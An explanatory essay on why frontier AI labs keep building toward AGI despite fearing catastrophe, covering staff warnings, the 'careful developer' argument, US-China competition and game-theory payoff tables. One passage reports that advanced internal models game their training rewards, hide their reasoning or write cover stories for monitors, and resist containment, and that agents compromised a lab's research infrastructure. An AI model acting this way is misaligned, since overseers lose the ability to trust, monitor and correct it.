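# The AI arms race dilemma: why developers who expect AGI soon keep building it despite safety concerns

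## The dilemma and the people who face it

People who face the AI arms race dilemma build the most capable AI systems and expect them to match or exceed human ability within a few years. They think the result could be catastrophic and would prefer to go slower, but they build anyway. A company that slows down risks falling behind its rivals, but if it presses ahead, it risks losing control of what it makes, as Axios put it in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The situation resembles an arms race because everyone would be safer if all held back, but nobody wants to be the only one who does.

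Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. People disagree about where that line falls, and some think AI has already crossed it. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) wrote in *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra came with a claim to have achieved AGI. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, even the labs' unreleased models had not reached superintelligence by late November 2026.

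Many of the worst fears concern superintelligence, which AGI could lead to through recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build its own more capable successors. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, each generation can help build the next, and AI may move quickly from human level to far beyond it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that this process was starting across the industry and had drastically sped up progress since about the summer.

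A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. The leading ones are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for a conditional pledge among researchers, also lists Meta AI and xAI in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China as frontier labs.

### Four beliefs

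The dilemma needs four beliefs at once:

1. AGI is near, a matter of years.
2. It may be catastrophic, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI.
3. Going slower would lower that risk.
4. One lab that stops alone will not stop the others.

The dilemma disappears for anyone who rejects one of these beliefs. Someone who expects AGI in forty years can accept the labs' work for now, because they think today's models are not the danger and a later generation will have to make the hard decision. Someone who thinks AGI is near but harmless sees ordinary commercial competition, in which moving fast is good.

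The third belief, that delay would help, holds only if people use the time for something that reduces the risk. Delay also postpones benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and on that view more people die with each year of delay. He also thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act as agents or to deceive anyone in a serious way, so researchers had almost nothing to study. He argues that an extra year or two spent on alignment (the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend) could now greatly reduce the danger. People who think alignment research can only advance alongside stronger models, or that it will fail however long it gets, have much less reason to want the time.

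The fourth belief matters because a lab that held the first three and thought its own halt would end the race should halt. Few people in the industry seem to think a single lab's halt would do that. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that progress may soon require a slowdown, but that no lab can risk starting one alone. A small case from early 2026 also supports the fourth belief. The US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after Anthropic refused a request on safety grounds, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Because this was only one contract moving between suppliers, it is weaker evidence about what would happen to the pace of the whole field if a leading lab stopped training.

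People can hold all four beliefs to different degrees, and they don't need to be certain of any of them to face the dilemma. A 10 percent chance of extinction is enough for the second to matter. Together, the four beliefs imply that a lab that stops alone would lose a lot and achieve little, but they don't show that building does any good. To show that, a lab must also argue that the outcome is better with it at the front than without it.

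### How near "near" is

For most of this debate's history the first belief was a forecast, but in 2026 it became closer to a work plan. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Before June 2026, OpenAI's coding agents together ran for fewer hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor.

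Hours of running time reveal little about quality, so the success rates that OpenAI published in November matter more. They cover tasks that researchers handed to agents and that the agents finished without anyone stepping in, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) relates:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
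| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed over the same months. The averages also combine very different success rates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of the work of monitoring training runs and 25 percent of the work of writing code that serves models to users. OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgment and credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the next version.

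None of this measures how much faster the models themselves improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure that at Anthropic. It estimated that the company's progress on clearly defined benchmark tasks was 1.9 times the historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup. The Rundown AI cautions that METR had no controlled experiment and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

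The figures don't establish when AGI will arrive, but the expected date is too soon for most remedies to be completed first. Laws, treaties and research programs take years, and March 2028 is less than a year and a half away. In the same September post that gave the target date, OpenAI wrote that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. The company has thus publicly committed to a schedule for a step toward that goal, although it says it would slow or stop if the risk became unacceptable.

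### What people inside the labs have said

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned in protest, and agreed with him. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger wrote that people at the company earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

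Hubinger evidently doesn't think his 10 percent risk over ten years is spread evenly, at roughly 1 percent a year. Gaydio, a British radio station, reported his clarification that the risk from present models is low and that he is worried about superintelligence, which would arise when AI builds a smarter version of itself, a process he said "is happening faster than we thought". Nearly all of the danger in his estimate therefore comes from systems that do not exist yet, and it depends on the first belief as much as on the second.

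It is unclear how literally to take the number, because nobody can derive it from past frequencies and, inside a lab, 10 percent may be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out. The same article lists estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer (10 to 20 percent for extinction), Elon Musk (as high as 20 percent) and Amodei (25 percent that things go "really, really badly"). These estimates are not directly comparable, because Amodei's phrase could cover outcomes other than extinction and the figures do not share a time frame.

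Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI systems at Anthropic, posted an account in a personal capacity the same week. It is the most useful of these statements because it covers all four beliefs and explains why people act as they do. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly in the next few years. They continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing less responsible developers who would abuse the technology or build it less safely. Many staff "desperately want to slow down", he wrote, and Marks had signed the July 2026 staff statement that asks for a slowdown. In his view, current methods can nudge a model toward better behavior but can't robustly align it. Insofar as a plan exists, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment work that they can align their successors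 better than people can align today's models. He stays because he hopes his safety research makes the worst outcomes less likely.

Marks added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. He gave no count, so this is one well-placed person's impression. If it's right, there are at least two possible explanations. Senior staff may worry more because they see more, including unreleased models. Or the people who joined early and rose may have come because they were already worried, in which case their seniority adds no evidence about the risk.

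Several OpenAI researchers also backed Coxon's warning, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. OpenAI itself states in *AI progress and recommendations* that it treats the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September, expects that people will permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die.

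By November the worry had shifted from future systems to ones already running inside the companies. Mills reported in Axios, drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. According to the sources, these models are far more powerful than the public ones (a research version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis) and have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The sources gave two technical reasons. Training models with rewards also makes them better at gaming those rewards, and the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for whoever monitors it.

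Staff disagree about what to do. Some think the problem is fixable, others want their companies to stop training new models, and there is also debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases.

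Mills's sources are anonymous, and Mills doesn't say what share of the staff "many employees" represents, so readers can't tell how common the fear is. On-the-record evidence supports part of it, though. OpenAI disclosed in September that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure in July, and that it had paused some training for two weeks as a result.

Critics have a simpler explanation: companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful, raises valuations and invites regulation that favors incumbents. Companies could well benefit in these ways, but the explanation fits Mills's report poorly, because anonymous employees who call a product too dangerous to sell and accuse their executives of losing touch with the risks are probably not trying to promote it.

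### What surveys add

Everyone quoted so far chose to speak. Surveys reach some of the people who didn't, but mostly outside the frontier labs. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In 2022 the typical machine learning researcher surveyed put a 5 percent chance on AI causing extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question named loss of control, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. In 2023 half of the respondents again gave 5 percent or more.

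Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, was one of roughly 20,000 people invited to take part in that round. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the perspective of people who already fear existential risk. If others declined for the same reason, the sample overrepresents people who are worried about that risk.

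In a newer survey from University College London, which asked an open-ended question, only 3 percent of AI researchers mentioned an apocalypse, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a secondhand account. The two surveys' results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5 percent chance when asked for a number and still name misinformation or job loss when asked what worries them. But the newer survey suggests that the second belief, held strongly enough to shape a person's working life, is much rarer among AI researchers at large than one might think from the September posts.

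The July statement is the closest thing to a head count of concerned lab employees, and its signers are spread unevenly across the labs. The copy of the list saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signers, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Anthropic, which supplied nearly half, has always attracted people who worry about AI. Staff who disagree had no statement to sign. Others may agree but keep quiet for fear of their employer, and some of the most worried will have quit already or never applied, so the list is biased in more than one direction. It is evidence that hundreds of people at competing labs, some of them very senior, want a slower pace, but it doesn't show what most lab employees think.

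### Three levels of the race

The word "race" covers three different contests, and arguments often slide from one to another.

Labs compete for customers, staff and investors. This pressure was visible at OpenAI over one weekend in September, when the company published an account of how AI was speeding up its research, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expressed hope for an industry slowdown in an essay (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Nolan adds that OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

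Countries, above all the United States and China, compete for military and economic advantage. A government can regulate every lab in its own country, which no lab can do, but it can't regulate labs abroad. Support for racing has limits even among national security experts. In a September 2026 survey reported in *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), most of them placed the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development, supported the survey.

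An individual employee decides only about their own work. The fourth belief applies here on a smaller scale, since one resignation will not stop a lab any more than one lab's halt will stop the industry. But a lab that halts gives up its place at the frontier, whereas an employee who leaves gives up a salary and influence inside the lab, and can take their skills elsewhere.

An argument for racing that works for countries can fail for labs or individual employees. Fear of China may be a reason for the United States to keep a lead, but it does not explain why OpenAI and Anthropic, both in San Francisco, must race each other. A rule that bound every American lab would end their race but not the one between countries. An employee can accept that their lab should keep building and still conclude that they personally should not help.

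## The argument that a careful developer should build it anyway

Founders of frontier labs have argued since 2015 that the world is safer with their lab in the race than without it. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not this developer does.
2. How dangerous it is depends on who builds it.
3. A developer has influence only at or near the front.
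4. This developer is more careful than whoever would lead in its place.
5. Its entry speeds up the field, but that does less harm than its care does good.

All five have to hold. Treating AI as inevitable is also in some tension with conceding that one more developer brings it forward. The claim has to be that somebody will build it anyway, and not much later.

### From Altman's email to Anthropic

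On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The emails are in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*, a LessWrong compilation of correspondence released through the two men's court case. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would support all regulation and whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. By late June Altman had a plan for a starting group of seven to ten people and a five-person board. The researchers' financial upside would not depend on what they built, which he hoped would remove some of the conflict of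 interest.

The May email contains little beyond the inevitability premise. Altman didn't explain why Google would be worse or ask whether a second project would speed up the first. Musk did have a reason to worry about Google. In an interview quoted in a reader's comment on the compilation, he recalled late-night conversations with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who he thought was not taking AI safety seriously enough.

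OpenAI developed the argument further in its 2018 Charter, which said the company "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. OpenAI also worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The company would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years.

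This promise follows from the argument, because once a careful project is about to succeed, a second developer has no worse alternative to prevent, and competing would only speed up development. The weak point is that OpenAI decides which projects count as value-aligned, and a lab that exists because its founders distrusted a rival will be reluctant to apply that label to others. OpenAI repeated the promise in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, listing it among the ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, left it out. He wrote that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Collaborating with a rival for a while is a much weaker commitment than ceasing to compete with it, although OpenAI had not openly withdrawn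 the original promise, since the Charter was still on its website in June 2026.

Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) puts less weight on who finishes first and more on where people can do useful safety research. It gives several reasons for working with the largest models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods, such as having models debate each other, work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how their methods change with scale. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone has to have one to demonstrate the danger.

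Anthropic acknowledged in the same document that research done for safety could accelerate the deployment of dangerous technology. The company had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, and began to deploy it only after the gap between it and the best public models had shrunk. A commenter on *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, a forum discussion of the document, recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front so that its research stayed relevant, but not in the lead, to avoid accelerating the race.

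That is secondhand, but a former employee describes the same stage. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and over time came to see pushing toward recursive self-improvement as desirable. Each step makes the last premise harder to satisfy, because a leading lab speeds up the field more than one that follows.

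### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) gives the fullest recent defense in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on people's choices and is not fixed like the odds in a roll of the dice, so people should ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it. He says a careful company can reduce the risk from everyone's models through a "Race to the Top", in which it shows that responsible practices are possible and uses competition to make rivals adopt them. He stresses that this is different from hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

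Amodei's best example is recruiting. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When such a candidate accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of X. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in X after hearing this from a few candidates. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. Rivals can also copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

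In Altman's version, the careful developer has to get there first, whereas Amodei argues that it can do good even if a rival finishes first, by making that rival more careful. Amodei adds in a footnote that a company can have this influence without leading. But he admits that a leading company has more of it, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Amodei's account of Anthropic's influence on other companies is firsthand, but he doesn't name the practices or the companies, and the account makes his own company look good. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that job candidates may cite a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give the other companies a false idea of what matters to recruits. *Two Anthropics*, a blog essay from May 2026, notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety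 frameworks that resemble Anthropic's, but that large labs under similar regulatory pressure might have written similar documents anyway. Even a harsh critic, CA23 (2026), grants in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, but nobody has shown that the effect is large.

### An example with invented numbers

The premises are about sizes, so it helps to put numbers on them. All of the following are made up:

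- If the careful lab is leading when dangerous systems arrive, the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent.
- If a rival is leading, the risk is 20 percent.
- By entering, the careful lab raises its chance of leading from zero to 30 percent.
- Its entry also speeds up the field, which leaves less time for safety work and adds 2 percentage points of risk whoever leads.

Without the careful lab, the risk is 20 percent. With it, the risk is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 + 2 = 19 percent. Entry helps, but only by one point. More generally, entry lowers the risk when

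change in the odds of leading × (rival's risk − careful lab's risk) > risk added by acceleration.

The left side here is 0.3 × 10 = 3 points, so the sign flips once acceleration adds more than 3 points. It also flips if the lab has overestimated either its chances or its care:

| Case | Risk if the careful lab stays out | Risk if it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 20% | 19% |
| Acceleration adds 4 points | 20% | 21% |
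| Chance of leading is only 15% | 20% | 20.5% |
| Careful lab's own risk is 15% | 20% | 20.5% |
| Rivals copy its practices, so their risk falls to 18% | 20% | 17.6% |

The last row includes the race to the top, in which rivals copy the careful lab. This more than doubles the benefit of entering, and the lab could then add as much as 4.4 points of risk through acceleration before doing net harm. Anthropic's case therefore depends heavily on whether rivals copy it.

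The example leaves out the benefits of AI and treats each lab's level of care as fixed, whereas in formal race models competition can reduce it. It mainly shows that the argument establishes little without estimates of the quantities involved. Two people can agree that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and that it speeds up the field, and still disagree about whether it should exist.

### Would somebody build it anyway?

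This premise is hard to deny for any single lab in 2026, because its rivals would continue if it stopped. It was much less obvious in 2015. One reader of the Altman emails argues that Musk's support for OpenAI greatly intensified a race in which Google's DeepMind had faced no real competition. Another thinks the founders made things much worse by joining the race in order to steer it, and should simply have refused to hasten AI. We can't know what would have happened without OpenAI, but Google had the researchers and the money, so it would probably have continued, perhaps more slowly. Still, founders who act on the premise help make it true, because each new lab adds to the competition that later founders consider unstoppable.

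In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, writing as So8res, accepts for the sake of argument that a lab might build AGI because it can't stop the others. He says he has no confident view on whether that is moral, but argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to "change the circumstances". He argues that a lab that thinks it is trapped in a race should tell the public so as clearly as it can. He thinks Amodei fails to do this, and complains that Amodei changed the subject in September when the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans.

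Amodei can reply that he has tried to change the circumstances by publicly asking for laws to slow the frontier down. But he has always had other reasons for building AI besides being unable to stop others. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks AI has great benefits, authoritarian states must not build it first, and people can build it safely. So convincing him that a worldwide halt was feasible would not be enough to make him want one.

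### Does it matter who builds it?

Anthropic's 2023 document sorts the possibilities by how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are already largely sufficient, so even a careless lab would probably avoid a catastrophic safety failure. In the pessimistic ones, safety is essentially unsolvable, so even a careful lab would fail. The builder's care makes a big difference to this risk only in the intermediate scenarios, where the problem is hard but a serious effort can solve it.

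Who builds AGI could also matter because of what a company or government might do with an AI that works as intended. Two of OpenAI's other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, described the goal in an email to Musk as avoiding "an AGI dictatorship". That danger remains even if alignment is easy. CA23 allows that Anthropic's strategy might be optimal if the risk of misalignment is negligible, presumably because the remaining dangers then depend mostly on who is in charge.

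Mowshowitz's main objection concerns the harder scenarios. He argues that Amodei must believe good operations and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, since nothing else would justify the strategy. He grants that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but he calls Anthropic's "top" "still woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, Anthropic is leading its rivals toward superintelligence and toward a safety standard that won't be enough when they arrive. He wrote in an earlier post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough.

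This objection changes the arithmetic less than it first appears to, because a careful lab's safety standard can be inadequate and still be better than a rival's. Suppose the risk is 60 percent if the careful lab leads and 70 percent if a rival does, with everything else as in the base case. Entry still lowers the risk from 70 to 69 percent.

But that one point compares differently with other ways to reduce the risk. Suppose an agreement to slow every lab down would cut the risk to 10 percent, nearly 60 points below what the race would produce. If the careful lab's entry made that agreement even two percentage points less likely, it would cancel out the lab's whole contribution. So someone who shares Mowshowitz's view of the difficulty should care less about whether Anthropic is safer than OpenAI and more about how Anthropic affects the chances of a limit on development that binds every lab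 at once.

Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people can't build AI safely. However, the company might not realize this in time. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists, and that the signs of being in one may be sudden and hard to spot.

### Does influence require leading?

Anthropic's research argument requires access to large models, but not to the best one. Mowshowitz points to Amodei's own footnote and concludes that a company can pursue a race to the top while in second place or tied for first.

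Using the same invented numbers, suppose the careful lab stays just behind the front and never leads. It adds only half a point of risk through acceleration, but cuts the rival's risk by 1.5 points instead of 2. The total risk is then 20 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 19 percent, against 17.6 percent if it competes for the lead. Competing is better in this case because the careful lab's own systems are so much safer. If they were only as safe as the rival's improved systems, at 18 percent, competing would bring the total risk to 20 percent, and staying behind would be better at 19 percent.

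Another reason to lead is to have time to slow down later. CA23 infers from Anthropic's actions that it plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead for alignment research before going further, though Amodei describes his strategy differently. Any lab that hopes to slow down near the end needs a lead long enough to be useful, and CA23 expects Anthropic's to be less than a month. A better argument in CA23 for staying near the front is that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. Legislators have more reason to listen to a company that would be bound by the law it recommends, though such a company also has a stronger incentive to recommend a law that suits it.

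### Every lab can believe it is the careful one

Zarkesh's letter is the most probing criticism of the premise that this developer is more careful than the alternative, partly because Zarkesh accepts so much of it. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team, and resigned about three months before publishing the letter. Zarkesh calls Anthropic's founding premise sincere and is confident that Amodei is driven by immense care for the world.

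If you believe your company is more likely than its competitors to do good, you have a strong altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and compromising on safety to do so becomes easier to justify. Zarkesh was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that risked letting Anthropic fall behind. People at Anthropic also have a reason to be suspicious of OpenAI, because the more charitably they view it, the harder it is to justify their own company's acceleration. Zarkesh adds that people whose identity is rooted in altruism find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work might be harmful, and reports not seeing the full extent of this motivated reasoning until after leaving.

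The letter's web address includes the phrase "competitive altruism", a pattern older than Anthropic. Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AI first. Brockman and Sutskever then told Musk that it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a safer lab. Continuing the pattern, the April Fools' post *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic* satirically proposes that worried staff quit and found another lab. A nonprofit board could fire the chief executive, an arrangement that the post presents as new although it has already been tried.

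Several labs can sincerely believe they are the most careful, though at most one of them can be right. Suppose two labs would each produce a 15 percent risk, and each estimates its own at 10 percent and the other's at 20. The first is already building. The second uses the base-case numbers and calculates that entering would lower the risk from 20 to 19 percent. Entering would actually raise the risk from 15 to 17 percent, because the second lab is no more careful than the first and its entry speeds up the race, but its staff would not think they had done anything wrong.

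An incentive to believe something doesn't make it false, and there is some evidence that Anthropic is different. CA23 thinks the company's strategy is deeply flawed but still finds its models "obviously less prosaically misaligned than OpenAI's", meaning better behaved in ordinary use. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with important safety precedents, valuable alignment research, and recent sacrifices that its rivals had not forced on it. Like those who stayed, people who resigned have a reason to be biased, in their case against the company.

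Zarkesh nonetheless finds the company's net effect hard to justify. The letter says Anthropic accelerated the race by pushing the frontier itself and by pressuring OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. It says Anthropic also helped China through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Zarkesh is more worried that Anthropic's hawkish view of competitors and of China has hampered cooperation. Zarkesh doesn't estimate the size of any of these effects, so the letter doesn't show whether the harm exceeds the good. The effect on cooperation is probably the most important, because a small change in the odds of an agreement can outweigh the real benefit of having a more careful developer.

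Zarkesh thinks Anthropic is in an extraordinary position to do good, and the letter asks it to stop resting its case on distrust, not to close. Zarkesh sees a test of this in OpenAI's decision to publish how well its models predict text, a closely guarded figure that labs could use to set a shared pace. Zarkesh calls the decision "a true olive branch", while allowing that OpenAI may expect such a measure to favor its own position. Any measure will draw reasonable objections, and people at Anthropic may find it hard to tell which of theirs are really about safety. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) argues that distrust could also weaken the race to the top, because Anthropic's example may have limited influence on labs that don't trust it.

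### The argument from China

Many people who don't believe that one San Francisco company is much safer than another still believe that the United States must stay ahead of China. In this version of the argument, the careful developer is a country, and the comparison is less about safety practices than about what each government would do with superintelligence. Amodei relies on this argument when he says that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

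Measures of the American lead in late 2026 disagree, partly because they use different units. In October, the state-owned China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the best Chinese models were about 3 percent behind their American rivals in performance, the smallest gap on record. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. Both could be right. A 3 percent difference in test scores can take months to close, and large differences in ability look small on tests where most top models score near the maximum. On either measure, the lead is less than a year.

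tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, point out that today's gap isn't the one that matters for a slowdown. What matters is the gap that would remain if American labs slowed down, and that depends on where Chinese capabilities come from. Some are homegrown, from China's own chips, talent and data. Others derive from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage, distillation and the use of American models in research. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because its effect is plausibly large and American labs could do something about it.

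Suppose, for illustration, that the lead is nine months and blocking distillation would halve the speed at which Chinese labs catch up. American labs could then stop for eighteen months before losing the lead. Distillation also weakens the case for racing, because if Chinese labs learn from American models, they soon get part of what an American lab gains by hurrying.

Even eighteen months may be far too little. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says the forecasting group thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. The group doesn't expect a year or two to be enough for anyone to work out with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the research. The American lead is far shorter than the slowdown the group thinks is necessary, so the United States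 can't get enough time by using up its lead. Lifland concludes that an international deal is likely necessary.

Some people conclude from America's short lead that it can't slow down, while Lifland concludes that it can't get to safety by winning, because the winner would have to build superintelligence before knowing how to control it. The disagreement is mostly about how long alignment will take. If a year of extra work would be enough, America could slow down for that long and still be ahead. Lifland suspects that Amodei believes something like this, though Amodei doesn't say so outright. If alignment takes ten years, no plausible lead is long enough. How bad each outcome would be also matters. Someone who fears Chinese dominance about as much as losing control of AI might accept a large risk of losing control to keep China from dominating.

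Mowshowitz takes a position between these. He thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to slow China down. Lifland would go further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. Lifland would resume development only if talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

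## How the prize for finishing first erodes safety

Whether the negotiations Lifland wants could work depends partly on what each side would do if it were confident the other would stop. If each would still keep building, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement will hold only if someone can punish cheating. If each would rather stop too, they are in a stag hunt, or assurance game, and mostly need to convince each other that they will stop.

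### One race, two possible games

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, derives both games from one model. Two labs (or countries) each decide whether to race or hold back. If neither builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If only one races, it finishes first, and if both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. Whoever finishes first may lose control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both. If it keeps control, it gains something and the other loses the same amount.

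Say that winning is worth 10 points, a catastrophe costs 90, and the winner has a 5 percent chance of losing control. The expected payoffs, with Lab A's first, are:

| 5% risk | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A holds back | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| Lab A races | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

If Lab B holds back, Lab A can expect 5 points from racing (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90) and nothing from holding back. If Lab B races, Lab A loses 4.5 points by racing and 14 by holding back. So racing is better for Lab A whatever Lab B does. The same is true for Lab B, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma in which both labs race and lose 4.5 points each, when they could have had 0 if both had held back.

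Now raise the chance of losing control to 20 percent and leave everything else alone:

| 20% risk | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A holds back | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| Lab A races | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

Lab A now loses 10 points by racing when Lab B holds back, so it does best to hold back too. But if Lab B races, Lab A still does better to race. This is the stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together and who each settle for a rabbit if they don't trust the others. It has two stable outcomes, both labs holding back and both racing, and both labs prefer the first.

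The game changes from one to the other when

chance of losing control > W / (W + C),

where W is the gain from winning and C is the cost of a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 percent. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, and at 99 times it is 1 percent. The post quotes an opponent, Hunter Ash, who thinks mutual restraint can't work unless the risk is "well north of 50%". In this model, that holds only for someone who thinks a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

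The formula leaves out the harm of losing to a rival, which is the usual reason people give for racing. That harm still matters because it affects how much the labs have to trust each other. At 20 percent risk, Lab A should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 44 percent chance that Lab B will. If Lab A thought defeat was as bad as a catastrophe, it would need to be at least 80 percent sure. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which states race despite a high probability of catastrophe because they think the alternative is guaranteed defeat. But defeat is guaranteed only if the other side races, so this is a stag hunt in which the states don't trust each other enough to hold back.

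Restraint also requires more trust when the risk is barely high enough to justify it. At a 12 percent risk, with the original payoffs, Lab A would need to be 81 percent sure that Lab B would hold back before doing so itself.

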